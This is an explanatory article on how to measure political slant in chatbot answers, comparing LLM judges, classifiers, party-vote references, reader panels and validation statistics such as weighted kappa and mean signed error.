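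Changing the judge is a more serious problem for anyone who tracks chatbots over time. The judges in *Clash of Languages* differed by 11 percentage points on identical texts. A tester who used the strictest judge one year and the most lenient the next would report a large improvement even if the chatbot hadn't changed. Haider and colleagues warn that their commercial model may become unavailable, which would force them to switch. Testers can avoid this by using an open-weight judge, whose files they can download and keep. They can also save the chatbots' answers and rescore them all whenever the judge changes.

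A judge's written explanations make its errors easier to find. If the judge penalises an answer for omitting an argument that the answer includes, a reader can spot the mistake, which they couldn't do from a probability alone. But an explanation may not mention everything that affected the score. For example, a model that has memorised an outlet's rating could repeat that rating and justify it with remarks about tone.

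Language model judges and trained classifiers can also fail in opposite ways. In *Investigating Bias in LLM-Based Bias Detection*, GPT-3.5 missed most partisan articles, while a BERT classifier trained on only 300 articles labelled almost everything partisan. The classifier scored an F1 of 79.9 for detecting partisan articles, against 26.2 for GPT-3.5. But two thirds of the articles were partisan, so a program that always answered "partisan" would have scored 80.

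Comparisons of language models with trained classifiers on news have given mixed results. Trhlik and Stenetorp found that GPT-3.5 matched 59.8% of AllSides labels in a test designed to prevent models from relying on familiar outlets. The best text-only model from Baly and colleagues had reached 51.4%. But when Haroon and colleagues tested models on titles, a trained RoBERTa model was slightly more accurate than GPT-4o on AllSides articles (52% against 50%). GPT-4o was much more accurate on Ad Fontes articles (69% against 35%), but 35% is close to guessing, so the RoBERTa model may have trained badly.

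None of these tests used chatbot answers. For chatbot answers, a judge seems the better starting point, mainly because its rubric can distinguish a balanced answer from a centrist one. A classifier may still be better for a large project that needs stable scores over several years, if the project trains it on labelled chatbot answers, as Faulborn and colleagues did.

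## Finding ground truth to check a scorer against

The analyst ratings behind most news classifiers cover only news, so they can't serve as ground truth for chatbot answers. A scorer trained on those ratings also needs to be checked against something else. The alternatives differ in what they can establish.

| Reference | What it can establish | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Party platforms and politicians' statements | Whether the scorer tells the two sides apart | Where the centre is |
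| Recorded votes | Which parties support a policy | How fairly a text discusses it |
| Trained coders | Whether the scorer applies a written rule as careful people do | Whether the rule is a good one |
| Politically balanced panels of ordinary readers | Whether people on both sides see a slant | Whether the text is accurate |
| Texts written to be left, right or balanced | Whether the scorer responds to lean when topic and style stay the same | How it handles subtler, real answers |

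### Texts from a known side

A Republican platform is right-wing by definition, so no one needs to rate it. A scorer that can't tell it from a Democratic platform isn't worth testing further, but passing this test proves little. A scorer that gives the Democratic platform −0.9 and the Republican one +0.3 separates them perfectly but may still have a strong slant. The midpoint of −0.3 doesn't measure that slant, because the two platforms may not be equally far from the centre.

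Politicians also write differently from chatbots, so a scorer could do well on speeches and badly on chatbot answers. *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news* (2026) reports that models trained on congressional speech transfer poorly even to television news. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) scored Reddit comments by their use of congressional phrases, and the scores correlated positively but modestly with each of seven other automated measures.

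Rozado's comparison of chatbots with members of Congress also included two experimental models, Leftwing GPT and Rightwing GPT, that had received extra training on politically biased data. Their answers are more suitable for checking a scorer because they have a known political slant and read like chatbot text, though they are probably far more partisan than anything a mainstream chatbot writes.

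The simplest way to get a balanced reference text is to write one. A writer can answer the same question from the left, from the right and from both sides, keeping the length and layout the same. These texts can test whether a scorer recognises two-sided answers. A second balanced version with the two sides in reverse order would show whether the score depends on which argument comes first. The balanced texts reflect the writer's own idea of balance, so other people should read them before a tester relies on them.

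Asking a language model to write texts with a given political lean is cheap, but the requested lean isn't a reliable label for the result. In Kennedy and colleagues' study, models sometimes failed to produce the lean they were asked for.

### Votes and party positions

Voting records show where parties stand on specific proposals. For *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026) collected 2,701 motions from the Dutch parliament, 10,584 from the Norwegian and 2,480 from the Spanish. They kept only the clauses that propose an action, since the preambles often contain persuasive language. They then had language models vote for or against each motion, with the option to abstain in the Spanish test, and compared the models' votes with the parties'.

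In all three countries, the models agreed most with left-wing and green parties and least with right-wing conservative and far-right ones. The models were mostly small and are all now outdated, so the method is of more lasting interest than the results.

The researchers also attributed each motion to different parties without changing its text. Suppose a model supports 600 of 1,000 motions when the prompt names no party, and 540 when the prompt attributes them all to Vox, a far-right Spanish party. The model's "entity bias" towards Vox is:

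(540 − 600) / 1,000 = −6%

In the real results, right-wing parties received the clearest and most consistent penalties. An LLM judge might show the same pattern, so testers should check whether changing a party's name in an answer changes the score.

Agreement with a party can be misleading, because a model that voted for every motion would agree most with whichever party supports the most motions, whatever that party's politics. Chen and colleagues also placed the models on a map of party positions, using a statistical link between parties' votes and experts' ratings of those parties. On social issues, the Dutch map puts the models near moderate or mildly traditional parties, although the models' votes agreed most with those of progressive parties. This may be because erratic voting pulls a model towards the middle of such a map.

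*Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) shows how much the choice of reference matters. Barmettler gave 66 models a questionnaire that Swiss politicians had also answered, and the models generally agreed most with parties on the left. He then had leading models vote on 48 real referendums, using summaries from the official booklets. Eight of them answered often enough to analyse, and most of these agreed most with centrist and centre-right parties. Agreement fell by 37 percentage points with the Social Democrats and by 6 with the centre-right FDP. Barmettler acknowledges that some of this drop comes from replacing four answer options with yes or no, but that doesn't explain why the closest parties changed.

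Grok voted yes in only three of the 48 referendums. It rejected 91% of the proposals where a yes was the progressive choice and 94% of those where it was the conservative one, which suggests a tendency to vote against change rather than a left or right lean. Votes might also partly reflect how far a model accommodates the presumed views of its tester, as Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) found for standard political questionnaires.

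Votes are more useful for checking a text scorer if the tester uses them only to establish the parties' positions. If left-wing parties supported a motion and right-wing parties opposed it, the tester can label an essay in favour of the motion as left and an essay against it as right. This doesn't require a model to vote. The method works only for motions that divide parties by ideology, though, since opposition parties sometimes vote against a government whose policy they like.

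### The Chalmers study of Swedish party positions

*Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Chalmers University of Technology, used party positions to assess texts from six models before Sweden's September 2026 election. The study combined 107 policy proposals with 77 writing tasks, such as speeches and opinion pieces. Each combination had a neutral, a positive and a negative version, which made 24,717 prompts per model and 148,302 in total.

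An LLM judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, labelled each text from "only pro" to "only con", or as a refusal. The researchers converted the labels into numbers from +2 to −2. When the neutral prompts asked about a third legal gender, for example, Grok wrote 11 texts that were only in favour, one mostly in favour, 25 balanced, 17 mostly against and 20 only against. Its position was:

(11 × 2 + 1 × 1 + 25 × 0 − 17 × 1 − 20 × 2) / 74 = −0.46

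The other five models averaged +0.83. The researchers also compared the models with Sweden's eight parliamentary parties on 97 of the proposals, using positions from popular online voter guides. The centre-left Social Democrats were closest to every model, at an average distance of 1.45 to 1.52 points, but none of the differences between parties was statistically significant. Grok was almost as close to the centre-right Moderates. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) presents the result as good news about neutrality.

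The distances are weak evidence for that conclusion. The voter guides record each party's position as −2, −1, +1 or +2, never 0. A model that always wrote balanced text would score 0 on every issue, so its distance from a party would be 1 where the party had a mild view and 2 where it had a strong one. Such a model would be closest to the party with the most mild views, whether that party was on the left or the right. Closeness to the Social Democrats may therefore depend more on how strongly that party answered the voter guides than on the models.

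The "neutral" prompts may not be neutral either. The paper's example is "Write an argumentative essay on why Sweden should adopt the Euro", which asks for one side of the argument. This could help explain why no model mostly opposed any of the 107 proposals in this part of the test.

The individual issues are more informative than the averages. On whether health and education staff should have to report undocumented migrants, Grok scored +1.22 and the other models averaged −0.03. But even these scores depend on an unvalidated judge, because Bruinsma and colleagues released the paper before finishing a check that used two human coders and 540 texts. The 148,302 machine-assigned labels therefore can't serve as a reference, though the party positions can.

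### The Washington Post's single coder

*Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026) describes a Washington Post test in which one reporter labelled six models' answers to 30 political questions. The models answered each question in at most 30 words, and the reporter marked whether each answer contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning position or both. ChatGPT's model gave only left-leaning arguments in 24 of its 30 answers (80%).

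With so few answers, a handful of disputed labels could change the ranking. The Decoder reports that 70% of DeepSeek's answers, 43% of Claude's and 40% of Grok's contained only left-leaning arguments. That puts DeepSeek three answers behind ChatGPT, and Claude one answer ahead of Grok.

The Post also asked each model every question five times and had a small OpenAI model, gpt-oss-20b, label those answers. Its labels matched the reporter's in 98% of cases, and the models' results stayed fairly stable. This match is good evidence that the reporter applied the rule consistently, but weaker evidence that the labels are right, since the reporter and gpt-oss-20b could both make the same error.

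A second human coder, working separately, would have identified the answers whose labels depend on personal judgement. If one coder leaned left and the other right, their disagreements would also show whether the labels favour a side. This would take little work, since 180 answers of up to 30 words come to at most 5,400 words. Neither coder should know which model wrote which answer.

The test has design problems that a second coder couldn't fix. An answer with four left-wing arguments and one right-wing argument counts as "both", just like an evenly balanced one. The 30-word limit also leaves little room for a second side, and Anthropic objected that Claude usually has more space for context. OpenAI couldn't replicate the findings, and Google couldn't reproduce Gemini's one-sided answers.

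### Asking ordinary Americans

The Post took its questions from a much larger study by the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall, in which members of the public judged the answers. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports 180,126 evaluations by 10,007 Americans, covering 24 language models and 30 political topics. Each person made about 18 evaluations, and each combination of model and topic received an average of 250.

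Respondents compared anonymised answers to the same question, so they couldn't react to a company's name. They judged whether an answer was slanted and in which direction, and the researchers averaged the judgements for each model. Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds* reports that OpenAI's o3 averaged −0.17, and that respondents saw a lean towards Democrats on 27 topics and no slant on the other three.

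A reference set should keep the full breakdown of judgements as well as the average, because different breakdowns can have the same average. If "left" counts as −1, "no slant" as 0 and "right" as +1, an average of −0.17 could mean that 30% of judgements were "left", 57% "no slant" and 13% "right", or that 17% were "left" and 83% "no slant". A model with the first breakdown would look slanted to far more people than a model with the second.

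Democrats and Republicans often agreed on the direction of the models' slant. Harrison (2025) reports in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* that respondents from both parties saw nearly all the models as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans saw a left-wing slant in the models of all eight companies and Democrats in those of seven, though Republicans thought it was stronger. Across all respondents, the perceived slant of OpenAI's models was four times that of Google's, while Google's and DeepSeek's were statistically indistinguishable from neutral.

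Because the parties agree on the direction of the slant, the results are hard to dismiss as Republican hostility to AI. But the parties disagree about its size, which leaves the neutral point uncertain.

When the researchers also instructed models to take a neutral stance, respondents saw less slant, particularly Republicans, and rated the answers as better. The neutral answers used more words such as "balance", "careful" and "complex". On the death penalty, a neutral answer from a Google model gave strong arguments on both sides, whereas an Alibaba model had argued for abolition without mentioning victims' families or deterrence. Adding the missing arguments improves an answer, but cautious wording alone might also make it seem more neutral, and a scorer trained on these ratings could learn to reward the wording.

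The lab's data can be downloaded, so testers could run a scorer on the rated answers and compare the results with readers' judgements. This would be a much more relevant test than running it on another set of news articles, even though the answers come from older models. It might also be difficult, since *AI's Political Architecture* reports that language models' ratings of political bias often differ from the public's.

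A balanced panel relies on the two sides' biases roughly cancelling out. *At Least Bias is Bipartisan*, a meta-analysis by Ditto and colleagues (2018), supports this assumption, finding nearly the same average partisan bias among liberals (a correlation of 0.235) and conservatives (0.255). But equal bias across many topics doesn't guarantee equal bias about AI. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* raises the concern that right-wing respondents may already have heard a lot about "woke AI". Hiding companies' names doesn't remove any resulting expectation of bias if respondents know a chatbot wrote the text.

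### How much agreement is possible

Human disagreement limits how well any scorer can match human ratings. Suppose ten people read an answer, and six call it left-leaning, three neutral and one right-leaning. A scorer gives the answer a single label, so it can agree with at most six of them. If readers split this way on every answer, the best possible scorer would match individual readers 60% of the time.

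Correlations have a similar limit. Each reader's rating combines a judgement that readers share with quirks of that reader's own. If the quirks are independent and equally large, the correlation *r* between two readers equals the share of the variation in ratings that comes from the shared judgement. A scorer that captured this judgement perfectly would still correlate at only √*r* with one reader. Averaging *k* readers cancels some of the quirks and raises the limit:

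highest expected correlation = √(k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r))

In Haider and colleagues' study, the doctoral students' ratings of news articles correlated at 0.756, so the limit for matching one student was √0.756, or 0.87. GPT-4o's 0.80 was closer to the best possible result than it looks. Ordinary readers would probably agree less about chatbot answers, many of which differ only slightly in lean. If two readers correlated at 0.25, the limits would be:

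| Readers averaged | Highest expected correlation |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.79 |
| 10 | 0.88 |
| 30 | 0.95 |

Even a perfect scorer would reach a correlation of only 0.50 with one such reader, but the same correlation with the average of 30 readers would be poor. Testers should therefore compare a scorer's correlation with the highest one the reference allows, rather than with a fixed pass mark.

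The formula treats disagreement as random, but some of it follows party lines. If Republicans rate an answer −0.30 on average and Democrats rate it −0.10, an evenly split panel averages −0.20 and a panel that is 70% Republican averages −0.24. Recruiting more people makes either figure more precise but can't show which mix of people is right. It's better to keep the two parties' averages separate and check whether the scorer is consistently closer to one of them.

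### When one side disputes a fact

One of the Post's questions was whether the United States should use its military to conquer territory for resources. Gemini was the only model to offer an argument in favour, so its answer counted as balanced. Many people would think the argument made the answer worse. The Decoder objects that some right-leaning positions in the test conflict with scientific consensus or universal human rights, and that a chatbot would have to treat facts or rights as matters of opinion to include them.

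The conquest question is mainly about values, but the same problem arises with facts. Suppose a user asks whether human activity is warming the climate, and the chatbot answers that it is, mainly through burning fossil fuels. The answer is accurate, but many conservatives dispute it, which raises the question of whether it is biased.

Part of the difficulty is that "bias" can mean either a political lean or unfairness. An answer scored −0.30 may well lean left, in the sense that Democrats are more likely than Republicans to write it. It doesn't follow that the answer is unfair or that the developer should change it. That conclusion assumes that a fair answer favours neither party, and people disagree about whether that is true.

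The case for putting accuracy first is that political parties would otherwise decide what counts as neutral. If disputing a fact were enough to make it biased, either party could move the neutral point by disputing more facts. A developer that wanted a bias score of zero would then have to make its chatbot hedge on settled facts. *AI's Political Architecture* recalls that in 2024 Gemini wouldn't say whether Hitler or Elon Musk's memes had harmed society more. Trump's executive order calls for both truth-seeking and neutrality, so a chatbot that hedged this way would fail the first requirement in order to meet the second.

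Supporters of perceived slant can reply that the people who decide which facts are settled have political views too. Hall points out to Harrison that some of today's accepted facts may turn out to be wrong. Hall's study avoided much of the problem by asking contentious questions without a clear right answer, such as whether to keep the death penalty. Accuracy can't settle such questions or detect selective coverage, such as an answer that lists five true facts in favour of a higher minimum wage and none against. If the aim is a chatbot that people on both sides trust, their judgement is the most direct evidence of success.

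Each argument seems right for a different kind of question. Perceived slant is a reasonable standard for questions of value, such as the death penalty, but a bad one for questions of fact, such as the causes of climate change. Most real questions mix facts and values, though, so separating the two kinds doesn't fully solve the problem.

Accuracy scores also need to be checked against a reference. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a test of 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that the fact-checker PolitiFact had rated on a six-point scale. The models struggled to reproduce the ratings, so an LLM judge shouldn't check facts from memory. PolitiFact's ratings are human judgements about claims its journalists chose to examine.

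Issues & Insights' *Artificial Ignorance* (2026) describes a test in which the research group Just Facts gave four chatbots 100 multiple-choice questions designed to draw out falsehoods from the left and from the right. Counting the two kinds separately is a good idea, because a chatbot can make many errors without leaning either way. But the balance of errors depends on the choice of questions. A tester who picks 50 common left-wing myths and 50 obscure right-wing ones will make almost any chatbot look left-wing.

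Accuracy and political lean may also be linked inside the models. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon and colleagues, 2024) examined reward models, which score answers during a chatbot's training. Reward models trained to score true statements above false ones also tended to score left-leaning political statements above right-leaning ones. One explanation is that the left-leaning statements were more often true. Another is that the datasets used to represent truth were themselves slanted.

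The lean was strongest on topics such as climate, energy and labour unions, and weakest or reversed on taxes and the death penalty. Truth could explain some of the lean on climate, but whether unions deserve support is partly a question of values. The study is therefore poor evidence that left-wing views are more often true, though it shows that training for truthfulness needn't produce political neutrality. Bruinsma and colleagues cite the study as one reason a single ideological score is hard to interpret.

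The best option is to score accuracy and slant separately. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports on a study by Forum AI that distinguished accuracy, bias and choice of sources. The headline figure combines all three, with 90% of election answers failing on at least one. The finding that nearly 36% contained a factual error is more useful, because a developer knows what to fix.

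With two scores, each combination calls for a different response:

| | Readers on both sides see no slant | Many readers see a slant |
|---|---|---|
| Factual claims are accurate | Keep the answer | Look for omissions and loaded wording, but keep the facts |
| Factual claims are wrong | Correct an error that a slant test would miss | Correct the errors, then ask readers again |

A tester can build such a reference set by listing each answer's factual claims, having people check them against cited evidence, and having a separate balanced panel rate the whole answer for slant. Accurate statements that one party disputes should be grouped separately. Suppose a scorer gives these statements an average of −0.40 and balanced answers about values an average of zero. A chatbot that answers every question well would score −0.08 if 20% of the questions concerned disputed facts, and −0.20 if half of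 them did.

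## Testing a scorer before using it

Before comparing chatbots, a tester can run the seven tests below on a scorer. The early tests take less work because nobody has to label chatbot answers, so the tester can reject a bad scorer before any labeling starts.

| Test | Material | Pass | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Known sides | Partisan texts, some in the style of chatbot answers | Left texts score below zero and right texts above | The scores overlap, or both sides land on the same side of zero |
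| 2. Neutral texts | Balanced answers and non-political answers | Scores cluster near zero | A constant lean, or a wide scatter |
| 3. Mirrored texts | Pairs with the parties or positions swapped | Equal and opposite scores | The two scores don't average zero |
| 4. Rewording | The same content in other words or layouts | Scores barely move | Bullet points or length change the lean |
| 5. Human labels | A sample of the real answers | High agreement and a mean error near zero | Low agreement, or errors towards one side |
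| 6. Separate errors | The same labels, split by chatbot and topic | Similar errors for every chatbot | One chatbot scores further left than people place it |
| 7. Second scorer | All the answers, scored by another method | The same conclusion | The conclusion depends on the scorer |

The tester should set the pass marks before running the tests, because it is easy to excuse a failure once the results are in. The pass marks depend on the smallest difference the tester wants to report. For example, detecting a gap of 0.10 between two chatbots on the signed score requires errors well below 0.10.

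### Texts of a known side

Testing a scorer on partisan texts shows whether it responds to politics at all. *The Neutral Mask* fitted a scorer to the internal activity of a small language model as the model processed 190,491 tweets by members of Congress. The scorer's AUC was 0.935, so a random Republican tweet would score further right than a random Democratic one 93.5% of the time.

AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it would stay the same if every score moved 0.50 to the left. The tester therefore needs to check both how well the scorer separates the groups and which side of zero each group falls on.

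### Balanced and non-political texts

*The Neutral Mask* applied its scorer to 84 prompts, one of which began "The best way to cook a steak is...". The training tweets all came from partisan politicians, so the scorer's high AUC can't show how it would score a sentence about steak. Finding that out requires testing the scorer on neutral texts.

Balanced answers should have an average score close to zero, and most of their individual scores should be close to zero too. If their scores have a standard deviation of 0.30, testing ten answers estimates the average only to within about 0.19, while testing 100 estimates it to within about 0.06.

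Non-political answers are most useful when the tester collects them from every chatbot in the comparison. If a scorer rates one chatbot's soup recipes 0.10 further left than another's, the likely cause is a difference in style, because the recipes have no political content. The effect of style may be larger or smaller in political answers, but a scorer that makes this error on recipes is unlikely to be reliable on answers about tax policy.

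Khetan and Khetan's study included a small version of the first two tests. On its scale, where positive scores are left-wing, the judges gave a left-leaning text an average of +50.1 and a right-leaning one −62.3, and placed the balanced text at +15.5. They separated the texts easily, but the balanced one was about 35 points from the left-leaning text and 78 from the right-leaning one.

Khetan and Khetan conclude that the judges strongly penalise right-leaning answers. That may be true, but they used only one text of each kind, and the right-leaning one may have scored worse because it was more extreme.

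### Mirrored texts

Mirrored pairs remove much of that doubt. The two texts match in everything except the side they favour, so an unbiased scorer gives them equal and opposite scores. Any other result reveals the scorer's offset for that pair:

offset = (score of the text + score of its mirror image) / 2

If an essay in favour of a higher minimum wage scores −0.60 and a matching essay against it scores +0.40, the offset is −0.10, the average of the two scores. Nobody has to decide how far left the first essay is, but the essays must be equally forceful, and someone other than the writer should check this.

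Swapping party names is simpler. In "Democrats blocked the bill, and Republicans accused them of putting party before country", the names can change places while every other word stays the same. The swap works only when both versions are plausible. A report that Republicans demanded a higher minimum wage and Democrats resisted would conflict with what a model has learned about how the parties usually vote.

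*Poli-Bias* ran into this problem when it swapped countries in descriptions of war crimes and other violations of international law. In 22.3% of the pairs involving rival countries, one of the tested models rejected the premise of one version but not the other. The researchers suspect that the rejected version clashed with what the model had learned about the two countries. They had tried to avoid such clashes by setting the events in the future and in towns with made-up names. They also swapped fictional countries to see how much the answers differed when the names had no real political associations. A tester could swap invented parties in the same way.

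A tester can also keep the text the same and change only its supposed author, as Chen and colleagues did with parliamentary motions. *Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?* (2026) describes an experiment in which language models, playing the parts of different people, judged posts by Spanish party leaders. Each post appeared once without an author and once under each of three leaders' names. For an American scorer, the tester could present the same quotation under a Democratic senator's name, under a Republican senator's name, and with no name.

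Hiding names from a scorer can change which side it says the answers favour while barely changing its average scores. When *Poli-Bias* hid the countries' names from its main judge, Claude Opus 4.5, the bias scores hardly changed and the tested models kept the same ranking. But the judge also recorded which country each pair of answers favoured. In pairs involving Israel where it named a favoured side, it chose Israel 78% of the time with the names visible and 50% with them hidden. For South Korea, the share fell from 84% to 65%. Checking only the size of the scores would have missed this change. The researchers can't tell whether the judge was prejudiced or was making legitimate use of background knowledge.

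LLM judges need one more reversal, which Khetan and Khetan propose for future work. The tester flips the scale in the instructions, so that left is negative instead of positive, and checks that the scores change sign without changing size.

### Rewording and reformatting

An answer with bullet points should get the same score as the same answer in paragraphs. The tester can take about 50 real answers, change one feature at a time, such as the headings, the layout or the opening pleasantries, and score them again. If adding headings moves scores 0.10 to the right on average, a chatbot that often uses headings will appear more right-wing than it is.

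Changing the words is riskier, because near-synonyms can differ politically. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) asked ten language models the same questions using contested terms from opposing sides, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". The answers to the two wordings differed by an average of 0.74 points on a five-point scale of political stance. A scorer may be right to react to such a swap, because the terms themselves lean politically. The test should therefore leave contested terms unchanged, and a person should check any paraphrases written by a language model.

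When a judge compares two answers, their order can affect the score too. The judges in *Poli-Bias* scored every pair twice, once in each order. Claude gave the same total both times for only 44% of pairs, and its two totals differed by an average of 0.83 points on a scale from 0 to 15. *Poli-Bias* used the average of the two totals.

They also measured how much "bias" their method found when there should have been none. They reworded only the opening line of a prompt, collected a new answer from the same model, and had Claude compare it with the old one. For scenarios about rival countries, these pairs scored 2.54 on average, against 3.78 when the countries swapped roles. About two thirds of the apparent bias was ordinary variation between two answers, so reporting only the 3.78 would greatly exaggerate the effect of the countries' names.

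### Correlation, signed error and weighted kappa

The remaining tests compare the scorer with people or with another scorer, and the errors they can detect depend on the statistic used. The most common statistic is correlation, which measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together. Suppose people rate five answers −0.6, −0.3, 0, +0.3 and +0.6, and a scorer gives them −0.8, −0.5, −0.2, +0.1 and +0.4. The correlation is a perfect 1, although every score is 0.2 too far left. Correlation misses this constant slant because the calculation first subtracts each rater's average from their scores.

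The mean signed error recovers it:

mean signed error = average of (scorer's score − human score)

The average error here is −0.2, so the scorer errs to the left on average. Errors in opposite directions cancel, so the tester should also report the average absolute error.

For labels such as left, centre and right, the usual choice is weighted kappa:

weighted kappa = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

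As with Krippendorff's alpha, a weighted kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The weights make larger disagreements count more. Confusing left with right counts twice as much as confusing left with centre under linear weights, and four times as much under quadratic weights. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) reports the linear version for ordered labels because unweighted kappa counts both mistakes equally.

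The invented scorer that labelled 135 of 300 balanced texts left and 55 right has a kappa of 0.40 without weights, 0.47 with linear weights and 0.54 with quadratic weights, so a reported kappa means little unless the reader knows which weights were used. Kappa falls when a scorer has a slant, but it doesn't show the direction. A scorer that made the same errors with left and right swapped, labelling 135 texts right and 55 left, would get the same three values.

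Agreement between judges is not evidence that they are neutral. Khetan and Khetan chose judges from across the political range in their early results, with a version of GPT furthest left and a version of Grok furthest right. The judges agreed very closely, with a quadratic-weighted kappa of 0.84 to 0.91, but their scores for the balanced text clustered around +15.5, with a standard deviation of only 1.6 points.

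Judges can also rank chatbots similarly but disagree about how biased they are. The second judge in *Poli-Bias*, GLM-4.7, scored every model 1.5 to 2.2 points higher than Claude did, but the two rankings correlated at 0.93. *Poli-Bias* also reports two versions of the intraclass correlation, another measure of agreement. The version that ignores constant differences between judges was 0.89, and the version that counts them was 0.74. Reporting both is useful because a large gap between them is a sign that one judge scores consistently higher than the other.

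### Human labels for the real answers

The next test uses a sample of the answers that the tester wants to compare, labeled by one of the groups of people described earlier. The sample should be mostly random, with some extra examples of rare kinds of answers, such as refusals.

Besides *Poli-Bias* and the study by Macmillan-Scott and colleagues, two other 2026 studies checked LLM judges against people in this way. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (Fu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) measured how far answers shift when users reveal their politics. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) introduced a judge for AI answers about the news.

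| Study | Sample | Annotators | Agreement between people | Judge against people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues | 100 answers | Three lab volunteers | Not given | Correlation 0.626 |
| Macmillan-Scott and colleagues | 200 answers | Three team members | Correlation 0.77 | Correlation 0.85 |
| *Poli-Bias* | 50 pairs of answers | Two master's students | Weighted kappa 0.75 | Weighted kappa 0.50 |
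| Goldfarb and colleagues | About 160 answers | Two experts | Krippendorff's alpha 0.72 | F1 0.86 |

The last column can't be used as a ranking, because the tasks and statistics differ. Fu and colleagues deliberately took their 100 answers from the condition in which the judges agreed least, so 0.626 probably understates the agreement on a typical sample. It is also unclear how high the correlation could have been, because there is no figure for how well the annotators agreed.

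Fu and colleagues study shifts between conditions. They assume that any bias in the judges stays about the same across conditions and so cancels out. Their human check covers only one condition, so it can't test this assumption.

In the study by Macmillan-Scott and colleagues, ratings from pairs of people correlated at 0.77 and ratings from pairs of LLM judges at 0.79. The judges therefore agreed with each other about as closely as people did, but this doesn't show that they were as accurate as people. The correlation between the people's median rating and the judges' median, which was 0.85, is more useful. When three raters correlate with each other at 0.77, their median can correlate with other ratings at about 0.95 at most, so the judges came fairly close to the limit.

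Even so, the human annotators and the judges disagreed on the category (for, neutral or against) of about one answer in five. One annotator also agreed less with the other two, apparently because this person often rated hedged answers as neutral. Instructions for annotators should therefore state how to label hedged answers.

In *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026), an automated judge rated how helpful and how technical answers were. Its ratings matched the average human rating better than people's ratings matched each other. This is probably because the human ratings were averaged, so the judge isn't necessarily better than a person.

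*Poli-Bias* developed its judge using labels from 20 annotators who had seen an earlier version's scores and marked whether they agreed. The final judge reached a weighted kappa of 0.74 against labels of this kind. The researchers warn that agreement with such labels is inflated for any judge that resembles the earlier one, so they also ran a blind study in which the annotators saw no scores, and the kappa was only 0.50.

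The drop from 0.74 to 0.50 probably overstates the inflation, because half of the blind sample consisted of the pairs on which the two judges disagreed most. Claude reached 0.69 on the random half, but that figure is very imprecise because it is based on about 25 pairs. The 132 labels that annotators had corrected after seeing the earlier scores are better evidence of inflation. On those, GLM-4.7 agreed with people slightly more than Claude did, although Claude was well ahead on the full set. Blind labelling takes little extra work, so there is no good reason to show annotators the scores first.

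Goldfarb and colleagues tuned their judge on one set of labelled answers and tested it on another. Its F1 was 0.86 for deciding whether an answer was neutral. The researchers assessed the direction of lean only in about 100 non-neutral answers. The experts' agreement on lean, measured by alpha, was 0.65, just below the researchers' preset minimum of 0.67. The judge's F1 for lean was 0.79 when common classes counted for more and 0.73 when all three classes counted equally. A tester who copied this design would also need to calculate the mean signed error, since F1 doesn't show which side the errors favour.

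Agreement also depends heavily on who the annotators are. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one judge with two panels that had rated the same 1,600 news summaries for quality. The judge's scores correlated at about 0.55 with those of three experts and 0.04 with those of five crowdworkers. The crowdworkers agreed well with each other, so they weren't guessing, but the experts' ratings predicted theirs no better than the judge's did. Larger versions of the judge didn't close the gap.

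The summaries had nothing to do with political lean, but a panel of political scientists and a panel of ordinary voters could easily differ in a similar way. The claim that a judge agrees with humans is therefore incomplete until the tester states which humans.

### Errors for each chatbot and topic

A scorer can be accurate on the whole sample and still rate one chatbot's answers as further left or right than people do. The tester can check for this differential error by calculating the mean signed error (the scorer's rating minus the human label) separately for each chatbot. If people label 100 answers from each of two chatbots, and the scorer's errors are independent with a standard deviation of 0.5 for both, each mean has a standard error of 0.05.

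| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled answers | 100 | 100 |
| Mean signed error | +0.02 | −0.15 |

The errors differ by 0.17. The 95% margin for that difference is:

1.96 × √(0.5² / 100 + 0.5² / 100) = 0.14

Since 0.17 is larger than 0.14, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, and the scorer treats the two chatbots differently. If people rated both chatbots as equally balanced, we would still expect the scorer to place B 0.17 further left. The average error over all 200 answers is only −0.065, so a tester who checked just that figure might have approved the scorer.

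Showing that a scorer is fair takes more labels than catching an unfair one, because every plausible difference between its errors has to be small enough to tolerate. If the errors had been +0.02 and −0.03, their difference would have been 0.05, well within the margin, but the true difference could have been as large as 0.19, which would ruin most comparisons. Reducing the margin to 0.05 would take about 770 labelled answers per chatbot.

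Asking both chatbots the same questions makes the comparison more precise, because some questions are hard to score whichever chatbot answers them. If the scorer's errors on the two answers to a question correlate at 0.5, the margin of error for 100 questions falls from 0.14 to 0.10.

Each topic needs the same check, since errors of +0.20 on taxes and −0.20 on immigration would average to zero. But dividing 100 answers among ten topics leaves ten per topic, and the margin for comparing two chatbots on one topic grows to 0.44. Three or four broad topics are more realistic. A tester who makes 20 such comparisons at the 95% level should expect about one false alarm.

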